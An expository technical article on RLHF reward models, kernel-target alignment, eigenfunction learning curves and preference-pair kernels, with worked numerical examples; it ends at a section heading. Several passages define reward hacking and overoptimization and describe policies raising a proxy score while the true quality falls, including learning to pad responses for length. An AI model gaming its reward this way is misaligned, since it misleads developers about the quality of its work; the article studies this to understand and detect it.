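# Kernel-Target Alignment and the Generalization of Reward Models

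## Reward models, embeddings and kernels

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good the response is. Developers train it on preference data, in which people or other AI systems have picked the better of two responses to the same prompt. They then train a separate language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores higher. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through the release of ChatGPT.

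Most reward models have two parts. A language model turns the prompt and response into a long vector, the embedding, and a small linear layer, the head, turns the embedding into a score. If the embedding stays fixed while the head learns, the reward model is a kernel method, and statisticians know a good deal about which patterns a kernel method learns from a few examples and which require many. A central quantity in the theory of kernel methods is kernel-target alignment, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the similarities between embeddings match the similarities between labels. The hope is that a developer could inspect the embeddings before training any policy and find where the score will go wrong.

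### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the usual three-step recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between responses and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model. For InstructGPT, the second step used about 33,000 prompts, and labelers ranked four to nine responses to each.

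To turn comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses and r is the reward. A reward gap of 1 means annotators pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) places the model among the random utility models from economics, in which a person has a utility for each option and picks the option whose utility is highest after noise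 is added. Gumbel-distributed noise gives the logistic curve above, while Gaussian noise gives a similar curve, the probit.

Training minimizes the negative log-probability of the choices that annotators actually made. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the loss is

−log σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r))

and the usual practice, according to Lambert, is a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

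A trained reward model is commonly used in two ways. Best-of-n selection draws n responses from an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the weights of the language model, called the policy, to raise the average score minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Reinforcement learning typically produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n does, so it is more likely to produce responses unlike those in the reward model's training comparisons.

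The proxy reward is the score that a developer optimizes. The gold reward is a better measure used to judge the result, such as human ratings or a stronger model's grades. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving, or while worsening, the thing it stands in for. Overoptimization is the case where gold reward falls as proxy reward rises. In a recent example, *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a weaker language model as the judge, and had a stronger model grade the same policy on a separate benchmark every 20 steps. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept climbing to 72%. Their proxy was a language model with a checklist, not a linear head, but Gao and colleagues had earlier measured the same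 rise and fall in gold reward for learned reward models.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. If any stochastic policy is allowed, an imperfect proxy meets this definition only when one of the two rewards is constant, which makes the proxy useless. So for practical purposes every learned reward is hackable, and what matters is whether optimization reaches the policies that hack it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to what a developer can observe. Reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward on the behavior of some base policy, but the correlation breaks down once training optimizes the proxy. Under this definition, reward hacking is a special case of distribution shift in which training itself causes the shift.

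Learned reward models are now one tool among several. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends these verifiable rewards over a learned approximation with flaws that the policy can exploit. For open-ended tasks, many developers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model grades one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this approach as strongly dependent on the grader. *CDRRM* (2026) reports a shift from reward models that only output a score toward ones that write a critique first, though Lambert finds that the newer models tend to do worse on reward-model benchmarks.

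### Why a linear head is a kernel method

Write h(x,y) for the embedding and u for the weights of the head, so that the reward is r(x,y) = u·h(x,y). For one comparison, let d be the difference vector, the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. A step of gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss then changes the weights by

Δu = η σ(−u·d) d

where η is the learning rate and σ(−u·d) is the probability that the current model gives to the wrong choice. Each comparison pushes the weights along its own difference vector, hard if the model ranks the pair wrongly and hardly at all if the model already ranks it correctly with confidence. It follows that the score of some other response y', to some other prompt x', changes by

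Δr(x',y') = η σ(−u·d) h(x',y')·d

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) derive this equation in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* and conclude that the wording of a response affects its change in score only through its embedding. A paraphrase with the same embedding gets the same change in score, even if it shares no words with the original.

Now expand the inner product. It equals the similarity of the new response to the chosen one, minus its similarity to the rejected one, where similarity means

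k = h(x,y)·h(x',y')

This k is the kernel. In general, a kernel gives the similarity of two inputs as an inner product of their feature vectors, and here the feature vectors are the embeddings. If training starts from u = 0, then after any number of steps the score of a response is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training responses. The scores can therefore be computed from the similarities without the embeddings. Rotating the whole embedding space doesn't change the similarities, so it doesn't change the scores, but stretching the space in one direction changes both.

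In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate of the embedding tracks how correct a response is, and the second tracks how much longer it is than average. (Real embeddings have thousands of coordinates, without such clear labels.) An annotator compares a response at (2, 3) with one at (1, 1) and picks the first, which is both more correct and longer. The difference vector is (1, 2). With weights at zero and a learning rate of 1, the step size is σ(0) = 0.5, so the new weights are (0.5, 1). The second column of numbers adds another comparison, in which the annotator picks a correct response of average length at (2, 0) over a long and less correct one at (1, 2), giving the difference vector (1, −2).

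| Unseen response | Embedding | Score after the first pair | Score after both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, average length | (3, 0) | 1.5 | 3.95 |
| Long, not correct at all | (0, 3) | 3.0 | −1.91 |
| Correct, shorter than average | (2, −1) | 0 | 3.27 |

After one pair, the long, useless response has the highest score of the three, even though the annotator made no mistake. The responses in that pair happened to differ more in length than in correctness, and the update follows the difference vector, whatever the annotator's reason for choosing. A policy trained at that point would learn to pad its responses. The second pair corrects this because it separates length from correctness, and it produces a large step (0.82 instead of 0.5) because the model had the ranking wrong.

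Training on the first pair did not change the score of the short, correct response, because its embedding is perpendicular to the difference vector. Likewise, if a response's embedding is perpendicular to every difference vector in the training set, its score stays at its initial value however long training runs.

### Ridge regression, eigenfunctions and Gaussian processes

Most of the theory concerns a slightly simpler learner than a Bradley-Terry model. Kernel ridge regression assumes that each training input comes with a numerical label and looks for the function f that minimizes

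(1/n) Σ (label − f(z))² + λ‖f‖²

where z stands for a prompt and response together, n is the number of examples and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large functions. For a linear head, ‖f‖ is just the length of the shortest weight vector that produces f. The solution has a closed form, f(z) = k(z)ᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹y, in which K is the n-by-n table of similarities among training points, k(z) lists the similarities of z to each of them, I is the identity matrix and y lists the labels. The logistic loss of a real reward model has no such formula, which is the main reason why theorists so often work with squared error.

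The penalty makes some functions cheaper than others, and eigenfunctions sort them by price. An eigenfunction φ is a pattern over inputs that only changes in scale when one averages it against the kernel:

average over z' of k(z,z') φ(z') = μ φ(z)

The average is over the training distribution, and the scale factor μ is the eigenvalue. The kernel is the sum of μφ(z)φ(z') over all the eigenfunctions φ.

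For a linear head, the embeddings of the training responses form a cloud of points, which may be long in one direction and thin in others. Each eigenfunction measures position along one axis of the cloud, and its eigenvalue is the average squared distance from the origin along that axis. A reward that varies along the long axis needs only a short weight vector, but one that varies along a thin axis needs a long weight vector, because the head has to magnify small differences. Ridge regression penalizes long weight vectors. Even with unlimited data, it recovers only a fraction μ/(μ + λ) of the reward's component along each axis, where μ is the axis's eigenvalue and λ is the penalty strength. With λ = 1, that is 90% for an eigenvalue of 9 and about 9% for an eigenvalue of 0.1.

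If embeddings vary a lot with length and only a little with factual accuracy, and the two are correlated in the comparisons, a reward model trained on a small dataset will mostly reward length. The distribution of embeddings also depends on which prompts and responses are included, so new prompts change the kernel's eigenfunctions even though its formula stays the same.

Ridge regression has a second, probabilistic interpretation, in which the head's weights u are drawn from a standard normal distribution before any data is seen. Each draw gives a different reward function, and across draws the covariance between the scores of two responses equals k. This distribution over functions is a Gaussian process (GP), which means that the function's values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. The kernel encodes all the prior assumptions about the function. After some noisy observations,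 the GP gives each new point a mean, which serves as the prediction, and a variance.

The GP's prediction, its posterior mean, is identical to the ridge solution when λ equals the noise variance divided by n. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) explain this result in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, and it goes back to Kimeldorf and Wahba (1970). The GP also provides a posterior variance, the remaining uncertainty about the reward at a point, which is the natural candidate for a warning signal.

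### When the whole network learns

Developers usually train the underlying language model along with the head, so the embeddings change during training. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) extends the kernel description to this case. It replaces each input's embedding with the gradient of the network's output on that input with respect to all the parameters, and the kernel is the inner product of two such gradients. As before, a small training step on one input changes the output on another in proportion to that inner product.

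For a reward model, the gradient with respect to the head is the embedding, so the NTK is the linear-head kernel plus a term from the layers below. Razin and colleagues hold the embeddings fixed in their derivation and note that this extra term depends on the architecture and is harder to interpret. In their experiments they train every parameter, and the results still match the predictions of the simpler analysis.

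An NTK exists for any network at any moment, but it may not describe a whole training run. In infinitely wide networks with suitable random starting weights, the kernel stays constant during gradient descent, and training becomes kernel regression. A pretrained language model has finite width and its weights are no longer random, so *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) uses the empirical NTK, which is computed from an actual finite network. The paper defines kernel behavior by two conditions. Each step must change the output roughly linearly in the parameters, and the gradients must stay close to their values before training. Whether real fine-tuning meets these conditions is an empirical question. The kernel also depends on the optimizer. For the early stage of training with Adam, the usual choice for language models, the paper derives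 a different kernel built from the signs of the gradients.

### What the theory has to deliver

For reward models, three questions decide whether any of this is useful:

- Which preferences can a model with a given embedding learn from few comparisons?
- Where do its scores fail once the responses no longer resemble the training data, either because the prompts changed or because a policy moved toward high scores?
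- Could anyone locate those failures from the embeddings in advance, before training the policy?

The evidence linking kernel-target alignment to reward model accuracy comes from theorems, measurements on trained networks and controlled experiments. The theorems rest on strong assumptions (fixed features, often squared error). Measurements can show whether those assumptions roughly hold in the networks measured. They can also show that alignment and accuracy rise together across models, but this may be only because larger models have more of both. To show that the embedding causes the difference in accuracy, researchers need a controlled experiment that changes one thing, such as the training pairs or the embedding, and keeps the rest the same. These experiments are much easier to run on small models, so their results may not fully apply to larger ones.

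Detection studies bear most directly on the last question, and they are the easiest to overinterpret. Such a study typically takes responses from a policy that has already hacked its reward and checks whether some quantity in embedding space separates them from ordinary responses. If it does, the hacking is detectable in the embeddings after the fact. To show that the quantity predicts hacking, the researchers would have to fix both the quantity and its threshold before the policy starts training, because a detector tuned on hacked responses is already fitted to the outcome it should predict.

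## Theory: how many examples a kernel needs to learn a target

Kernel theory offers two ways to estimate what a linear head can learn from a few hundred examples. The older is kernel-target alignment, a single number that a developer can compute from embeddings and labels without training anything. The newer is a learning curve, which gives the expected error at each training set size but requires knowing how the target is spread over the kernel's eigenfunctions. The two methods can rank the same pair of targets in opposite orders. Both apply to squared-error regression with one label per response. The next section covers comparisons between responses.

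### Alignment and centering

Take n examples with labels of +1 or −1, listed in y. A kernel made to order for these labels would give a similarity of +1 to any two examples with the same label and −1 to any two with different labels. The table of those ideal similarities is yyᵀ. In *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (2001), Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues treat this table and the actual similarity table K as two long lists of n² numbers, and take the cosine of the angle between them:

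A = yᵀKy / (n‖K‖_F)

The Frobenius norm ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K, and n is the Frobenius norm of yyᵀ. The numerator adds up the similarities of all same-label pairs and subtracts those of all different-label pairs. A can't be negative, because the entries of both K and yyᵀ are inner products. Rescaling the whole kernel doesn't change A.

Suppose four responses have embeddings (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the first coordinate tracks correctness and the second tracks length, and the labels match correctness. The alignment is 0.71. If the second coordinate is ±3 instead of ±1, the alignment drops to 0.11. A linear head can separate the labels perfectly in both cases, but in the second case most of the similarity between responses comes from length, which is unrelated to the labels.

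Low alignment is therefore normal for embeddings with many active directions. If embeddings vary equally in 4,096 independent directions, their alignment with every linear target is only 1/64, yet 4,096 noise-free examples are enough to determine the target exactly.

Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) show a flaw in the original definition with a simple example in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*. A fraction α of the inputs are at −1 on a line and have the label −1, and the rest are at +1 and have the label +1. The kernel is the product of the two positions plus 1. The problem is equally trivial for every α strictly between 0 and 1, but the alignment is √(α² + (1−α)²), which is 0.71 for balanced classes and 0.91 when 90% of the inputs belong to one class. A developer comparing datasets by alignment would wrongly conclude that the kernel suits the unbalanced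 one better.

To fix this, they subtract the average embedding from every embedding before computing similarities. In matrix form, K becomes K_c = HKH, where H is the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/n. They center the label table the same way, and define centered alignment, written ρ, as the cosine between the two centered tables. In the example, ρ equals 1 for every α between 0 and 1.

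How much centering matters depends on the data. Cortes and colleagues computed centered and original alignment for a range of kernels on five standard datasets, then correlated each measure with the kernels' accuracy. On four datasets, the correlations were 0.94 to 0.998 for centered alignment and 0.86 to 0.99 for the original. On the fifth, splice, the correlation was 0.95 for centered alignment and −0.45 for the original, so choosing kernels by the original formula would have favored less accurate ones. Centering takes very little computation, so there is little reason to skip it.

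Developers can only compute alignment on a sample, and theorems that bound the sample value's error give weaker guarantees than they seem to. Cortes and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, but the constants are large. Even in the most favorable case, their inequality needs about 5 million labeled examples to guarantee an estimate within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence. Real estimates are surely much more accurate than that, though the theorem doesn't prove it. *New Probabilistic Bounds on Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors of Random Kernel Matrices* (Reyhani, Hino and Vigário, 2012) bounds the error for the original alignment in terms of the kernel matrix's eigenvalues. This guarantee weakens as the gap between the two largest eigenvalues widens, and its leading term doesn't shrink as n grows.

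Tuning a kernel to raise its alignment is riskier than measuring the alignment of a fixed one. Cristianini and colleagues reweighted the eigenvectors of a linear kernel to fit the labels of a breast cancer dataset. With 80% of the labels available, alignment on the remaining examples rose from 0.09 to 0.22. With only 20% available, alignment on the labeled examples rose from 0.07 to 0.27, but alignment on the rest fell from 0.08 to 0.03. Anyone who chooses a layer or adapts an embedding to increase alignment should check the result on labels not used to make that choice.

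### What the original bounds promise

High alignment does guarantee a low error rate for the expected Parzen window classifier. To classify an input x, this predictor averages label times similarity to x over the entire data distribution and takes the sign of the result. It is unusual in that it involves no fitting and no finite training set. Cristianini and colleagues bound its error rate by roughly 1 − A.

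Their proof contains a mistake. As Cortes and colleagues point out, it implicitly assumes that every input has the same average squared similarity to the others, which holds only in trivial cases. The corrected bound, for centered alignment, is

error rate ≤ 1 − ρ/Γ

where Γ compares the most extreme input with a typical one. For each input, take the root-mean-square of its centered similarities to all the others. Γ is the largest such value divided by the root-mean-square over all pairs. It is at least 1, and a single response with an unusually long embedding can make it large. For regression with labels scaled to an average square of 1, the bound is simpler: the same predictor, without the sign, has a mean squared error of at most 2(1 − ρ).

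These inequalities are weak at the alignments that high-dimensional embeddings tend to have. Random guessing on balanced classes gives an error rate of 0.5, so the first bound improves on guessing only if ρ exceeds Γ/2. Predicting zero everywhere gives a squared error of 1, so the second bound is useful only if ρ exceeds 0.5. Neither bound describes the head that ridge regression or gradient descent would produce from n examples, and a low alignment doesn't imply that the target is hard to learn.

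### Learnability and its conservation

Finding the error for each n requires looking at the eigenfunctions separately. We write the target as f = Σ vᵢφᵢ, where φᵢ is the i-th eigenfunction, with eigenvalue μᵢ, and vᵢ is the target's coefficient on it. We call vᵢ² the target's power in φᵢ and assume that the powers add up to 1.

Peter Sollich found the learning-curve formula for Gaussian processes in 2001. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan derived it again for kernel regression in 2020. In *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020), the same three researchers extended it to noisy labels and to targets that the kernel can only partly express. They used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging over random training sets. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same result mostly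 with linear algebra, and its derivation is easier to follow.

It starts from the fact that ridge regression is linear in the labels. Without noise, the learned coefficients v̂ are therefore a matrix times the true ones:

v̂ = Tv, with T = MΦ(ΦᵀMΦ + nλI)⁻¹Φᵀ

Here M is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and Φ lists the value of every eigenfunction at every training point. The diagonal entry Tᵢᵢ is the fraction of φᵢ that the head recovers when φᵢ is the whole target. Its average over training sets, Lᵢ, is the learnability of φᵢ. The off-diagonal entries measure how much of one eigenfunction appears in the head's prediction when the target is another.

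Next, add up the diagonal entries. Since ΦᵀMΦ is just the similarity table K, and the factors of a product can rotate inside a trace, the sum equals the trace of K(K + nλI)⁻¹. With no ridge penalty and an invertible K, this is the trace of an n-by-n identity matrix, which is n. So the learnabilities add up to exactly n, and with a penalty they add up to less. Simon and colleagues call this the conservation of learnability. It holds for every kernel and every training set, and for any complete set of orthogonal functions, with no approximation at all. (For a linear head, K stops being invertible once n exceeds the number of embedding coordinates, and the sum then stays at that number.)

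Each example thus adds one unit of learnability, which the kernel divides among the eigenfunctions. Raising one eigenvalue makes its eigenfunction more learnable and can only make the others less so. A developer who changes an embedding to make one preference easier to learn therefore makes other patterns harder to learn from the same number of examples, which is fine if those patterns are irrelevant.

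The law also gives lower bounds on sample complexity, the number of examples needed to reach a given error. Take d inputs that are each +1 or −1, and let the target be their parity, which is whether the number of +1s is even or odd. For odd d and any kernel that is unchanged when all the inputs are rotated together, parity is the least learnable of a group of 2^(d−1) eigenfunctions. The learnabilities in this group sum to at most n, the number of examples, so parity's learnability is at most n/2^(d−1). Simon and colleagues show that the mean squared error of a unit-power target is at least (1 − L)², where L is its learnability. Parity is simple to state, but with 21 inputs, such a kernel needs more than half a million examples to bring the error below 0.25.

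### The average learning curve

Conservation fixes the total learnability but not each eigenfunction's share of it. To find the shares, Simon and colleagues assume that the entries of Φ behave like independent Gaussian random numbers. Real eigenfunctions don't satisfy this assumption, because they are all functions of the same inputs, but it is needed only for averages. Under the assumption, flipping the sign of one row of Φ doesn't change the distribution of Φ, so the off-diagonal entries of T average to zero, which means that no eigenfunction is systematically mistaken for another.

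For a diagonal entry, they separate eigenfunction i from the rest with a standard matrix identity. The entry takes the form nμᵢ/(nμᵢ + κᵢ), where κᵢ depends on the training points and on the other eigenvalues. When there are many eigenfunctions, removing one hardly changes κᵢ, so it is nearly the same for all of them, and its random fluctuations are small. That leaves a single unknown, κ:

Lᵢ = nμᵢ/(nμᵢ + κ)

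Without a penalty, the conservation law determines κ, because the learnabilities have to add up to n. With a penalty, κ solves

κ = nλ + Σ κμᵢ/(nμᵢ + κ)

An eigenfunction is half learned when n times its eigenvalue equals κ. Eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues are learned first, a tendency called spectral bias. If λ stays fixed while n grows, κ/n approaches λ and the learnability approaches μ/(μ + λ), the ceiling for unlimited data from the previous section.

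The error has two sources. The learned coefficient is on average Lᵢvᵢ, so the missing part contributes (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² for each eigenfunction. The coefficients also fluctuate from one training set to another, with a variance of E·Lᵢ²/n, where E is the total error itself. Labels may carry noise of variance σ² too. Adding these up gives E = Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ² + E·ΣLᵢ²/n, and solving for E gives

E = [n/(n − ΣLᵢ²)] × [Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²]

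This is the expected squared error on new labels with the same noise. The first bracket depends only on the kernel, the penalty and n, so it multiplies every target's error by the same amount. Simon and colleagues describe it as the factor by which the method overfits pure noise. It becomes very large if n eigenfunctions are almost fully learned and the rest hardly at all, which is why more data can temporarily make predictions worse.

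Canatar and colleagues add that any part of the target with zero eigenvalue acts as noise. If a reward depends nonlinearly on the embedding, for example, a linear head can't represent the nonlinear part, and that part also adds error to its estimate of the rest.

Developers often train reward models without an explicit ridge penalty λ. But Simon and colleagues, drawing on a theorem by Ali and others, treat stopping gradient descent early as roughly equivalent to a ridge penalty inversely proportional to training time. When this effective penalty is the main limit on performance, adding examples without training longer barely reduces the error. A reward model trained for a single pass over its data may therefore behave as if it had a ridge penalty, even if its developers didn't set one.

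The curve is an approximation, except for the conservation law, which is exact. Its derivations assume many examples and Gaussian-like features, and the second assumption is not quite right for some noisy, low-dimensional problems. The main support for the curve comes from empirical tests, which the section on measurements covers. The curve also assumes that test inputs come from the training distribution. A later section removes this assumption by changing how the eigenfunctions' errors combine.

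### Cumulative power

The formula depends on the target only through its powers vᵢ², so a natural summary of the target is its cumulative power C(m), the share of its power in the m eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. If C(m) rises quickly, the target consists mostly of patterns that the kernel learns early.

Canatar and colleagues use this curve to compare two targets on the same kernel and data distribution. Without label noise, if one target has the higher C(m) at every m, it also has the lower error relative to its total power at every n. If the two curves cross, this result does not apply, and which target has the lower relative error can depend on the amount of data.

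### Two targets that change places

A small example with no ridge penalty and no noise shows how this happens. The kernel has 111 eigenfunctions: one with eigenvalue 1, ten with eigenvalue 0.1 and a hundred with eigenvalue 0.01. The eigenvalues in each of these three blocks sum to 1. Every eigenfunction in the example averages to zero, so centering makes no difference.

Target X has half its power in the top eigenfunction and half spread over the hundred tail eigenfunctions. Target Y has all its power in the middle block. Alignment over the whole distribution is Σμᵢvᵢ²/√(Σμᵢ²), which gives 0.48 for X and 0.095 for Y, so X is about five times as aligned with the kernel as Y.

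| Examples | κ | Learnability: top, middle, tail | Common factor | Error of X before the factor | Error of Y before the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.47 | 0.45, 0.075, 0.008 | 1.15 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 0.85, 0.37, 0.055 | 1.31 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 0.985, 0.87, 0.40 | 1.98 | 0.18 | 0.017 |

X has lower error than Y at two examples, but Y overtakes it between eight and nine, and by fifty examples X, the better-aligned target, has more than ten times the error of Y. X improves quickly at first because the top eigenfunction is easy to learn, but its remaining error falls only as the tail is learned. At n = 10, the tail already accounts for more than half of the ten available units of learnability, but these are spread across a hundred eigenfunctions. The cumulative curves also cross. C is 0.5 for X and 0 for Y after one eigenfunction, and 0.5 for X and 1 for Y after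 eleven.

Alignment is misleading here because it weights power by eigenvalue, so its value is almost the same whether the rest of X lies in the middle block or in the tail. Moving that half from the tail to the middle block would raise X's alignment only from 0.48 to 0.52, but it would cut the error at fifty examples from 0.18 to 0.008, again before multiplying by the common factor.

What alignment does describe is the very start of the curve. Simon and colleagues give the initial slope of the error for a single eigenfunction. Extended to a whole target and rewritten in terms of alignment, without noise or penalty, it becomes

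initial slope = 1/D − 2A/√D, where D = (Σμᵢ)²/Σμᵢ²

D is an effective number of directions, about 8.1 in this example. The slope is −0.21 per example for X and +0.06 for Y, so the first example makes predictions of Y slightly worse than predicting zero. For a fixed kernel, ranking targets by alignment also ranks them by how fast their error initially falls. Comparing two language models as bases for a reward model involves two kernels, which usually have different values of D. When they do, equal alignments don't even imply equal initial slopes.

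In a reward model, X could represent a preference that depends half on one conspicuous property, such as length, and half on many subtle ones. After ten examples, the head has recovered 85% of the conspicuous part and about 5% of the rest. It would score reasonably well on held-out data while rewarding mostly length, and a developer who checked only alignment would conclude that the embedding matches the labels well. Y could represent a preference that depends on ten moderately visible properties. Its low alignment makes it look hard to learn, but the head has nearly learned it after fifty examples.

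A developer who wants the curve rather than the number needs the eigenvalues of K and the target's coefficients on its eigenvectors. Both come from the same similarity table and labels, so the extra computation is mainly an eigendecomposition. The tail coefficients are hard to estimate because each is small and noisy labels spread power over all the eigenvectors. A long tail in an estimated C(m) may therefore be a real but subtle preference or just disagreement among annotators.

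### Cutting off the tail

The formula also suggests that ridge regression isn't always the best way to exploit a well-aligned target. To suppress noise in the tail, the penalty has to be fairly strong, and then it shrinks the useful components too. Amini, Baumgartner and Feng, in *Target alignment in truncated kernel ridge regression* (2022), study an alternative that keeps only the top r eigenvectors of the kernel matrix and applies a penalty within that set. If ξᵢ is the target's component on the i-th eigenvector, the expected error of this truncated method is exactly

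Σ_{i≤r} (λ/(μᵢ + λ))²ξᵢ² + Σ_{i>r} ξᵢ² + (σ²/n) Σ_{i≤r} (μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ))²

The terms in the error formula are the shrinkage of the components the method keeps, the loss of the components it discards, and the noise it fits. The formula requires no Gaussian assumption because Amini and colleagues hold the inputs fixed and average only over the label noise. It therefore gives the error only at the training inputs, but they argue that for large n this approximates the error on new inputs from the same distribution.

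Their main result assumes that eigenvalues fall off as i^(−α) and squared target components as i^(−2γα−1), so a larger γ means the target is more concentrated in the components with the largest eigenvalues. With the best settings, the error of truncated ridge regression falls in proportion to (σ²/n)^s, where s = 2γα/(2γα + 1). Ordinary ridge regression achieves the same rate up to γ = 1, but better alignment beyond that point does not improve its rate. For example, with α = 1 and γ = 3, s is 6/7 for the truncated method and 2/3 for the ordinary one. At n = 10,000 and σ = 1, ignoring constants, the errors are about 0.0004 and 0.002, respectively.

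For reward models, the result is a reason to consider fitting the head on a limited number, r, of principal directions, at least when annotators' preferences concentrate there. But the choice of r matters a great deal, because Amini and colleagues show that when the target lies in a band of eigenvectors, the error can rise, fall and rise again as r increases. A cutoff just before the band discards the whole signal. For target X above, any r between 1 and 11 would discard the subtle half of the preference, and no amount of further data would recover it.

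### A bound without Gaussian features

*On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR* (Liu, Fokoue and colleagues, 2026) drops the Gaussian assumption for new inputs as well. It compares the kernel matrix of the actual training set with that of an "optimal" training set of the same size, and bounds how much the difference between the two can change a prediction. The bound holds for finite n. It is small if the target lies on eigenvectors that nearly coincide in the two matrices and whose eigenvalues are large and well separated from neighboring ones.

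Unlike the average learning curve, the bound depends on the gaps between eigenvalues. When two eigenvalues are close, a small change in the data can rotate their eigenvectors into each other, which makes estimates of either one unreliable. But rotation within a group of equal eigenvalues doesn't harm prediction, since the kernel weights every direction in the group equally. The bound nevertheless divides by the gaps and becomes infinite when they vanish. If the ideal matrix had the ten equal eigenvalues of the middle block, the bound would give no information about Y, while the average theory predicts a small error. A developer also doesn't have the optimal training set to compare with. The paper suggests an empirical estimator, but the theorem is more useful for explaining what makes an estimate fragile than for predicting an error.

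Liu and colleagues also argue that training error is of very little use for judging generalization, since a full-rank kernel matrix can fit any labels almost perfectly if the penalty is small enough. This is consistent with the average theory, in which training error equals the error on new data times (nλ/κ)². At a substantial penalty, a developer who knows κ can divide the training error by that factor to recover the error on new data. As the penalty goes to zero, both the factor and the training error go to zero, so the training error alone gives no information about the error on new data.

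Their claim that the ridge penalty rarely matters is harder to accept in general. They placed synthetic targets on single eigenvectors and found that error was higher for eigenvectors lower in the list, and that the penalty helped slightly, only for targets near the bottom. A small effect makes sense when the relevant eigenvalues are far larger than the penalty. With noisy labels, however, Canatar and colleagues find peaks in the error that stronger regularization reduces. Preference labels are noisy, and the subtle parts of a preference may well lie near the bottom of the list, so ignoring the penalty is risky for a reward model.

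## Theory: learning a reward from comparisons, and what its uncertainty can see

To carry the theory over from scores to comparisons, we need a measure of how similar one comparison is to another.

Take a comparison between responses a and b, and another between a′ and b′. A linear head predicts the reward gap u·(h(a) − h(b)) for the first, so the difference of the two embeddings now does the job that a single embedding did before. The similarity of the two comparisons is the inner product of their differences, which expands to

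k(a,a′) + k(b,b′) − k(a,b′) − k(b,a′)

*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dueling kernel. It relies on a result by Pásztor and others that the reward gap has the same norm under this pair kernel as the reward has under k, so a ridge penalty on one is a ridge penalty on the other. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe the Gaussian-process (GP) version, in which a GP prior on the reward gives a GP prior on gaps because a gap is a linear function of the reward.

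Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so subtracting their embeddings cancels any part that depends only on the prompt. If a dataset's embeddings vary mostly by topic, the topic directions have the largest eigenvalues in the single-response kernel and an eigenvalue of zero in the pair kernel. Kayal and colleagues cite a proof that the pair kernel's eigenvalues are twice those of the single-response kernel, but that result holds for pairs drawn independently from one centered pool. When the two responses share a prompt, the pair kernel's eigenvalues depend only on the variation within prompts. A developer who wants a learning curve for a preference dataset should therefore compute the eigenvalues from the difference vectors.

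### Alignment on preference pairs

Write every pair as chosen minus rejected, so that every label is +1. The numerator of the alignment formula, yᵀKy, is then the sum of all the entries of K, which equals the squared length of the summed difference vectors:

A = ‖Σ dᵢ‖² / (n‖K‖_F)

Reversing a pair changes the sign of both its difference vector and its label, so preference alignment doesn't depend on the order of the two items in each pair. It therefore measures whether the chosen-minus-rejected differences share a direction. It is 1 if all these difference vectors are identical, 1/√n if they have equal lengths and are all perpendicular to each other, and 0 if they sum to zero.

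The two comparisons in the earlier example had difference vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2), where the first coordinate is correctness and the second is length. Their alignment is 0.24, although a head that uses only correctness ranks both pairs correctly. If the length differences were ±0.5 instead of ±2, the alignment would be 0.97. As with single responses, variation in irrelevant directions lowers alignment, and alignment mainly describes the start of training. With the weights at zero, the first full gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss points along the sum of the difference vectors, which also appears in the numerator of the alignment.

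Label noise also lowers alignment. If annotators reverse a random quarter of their choices, the average difference vector shrinks by half, and on a large dataset the alignment falls to about a quarter of its value, since ‖K‖_F doesn't change. Two datasets that reflect the same preference can have very different alignments because one group of annotators was more careful.

Centering needs special care here. The previous section recommended subtracting the average embedding before computing alignment. On pairs that are all written as chosen minus rejected, the labels are all +1, so centering turns every label into zero and leaves centered alignment undefined. It also subtracts the average difference vector, which is the very signal that alignment should measure. The solution is to enter every pair twice, once as d with label +1 and once as −d with label −1. Both averages are then exactly zero,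 centering has no effect, and the alignment equals the uncentered value above. (Randomly choosing the order of each pair achieves roughly the same thing on a large dataset.)

### An error bound shaped by the data

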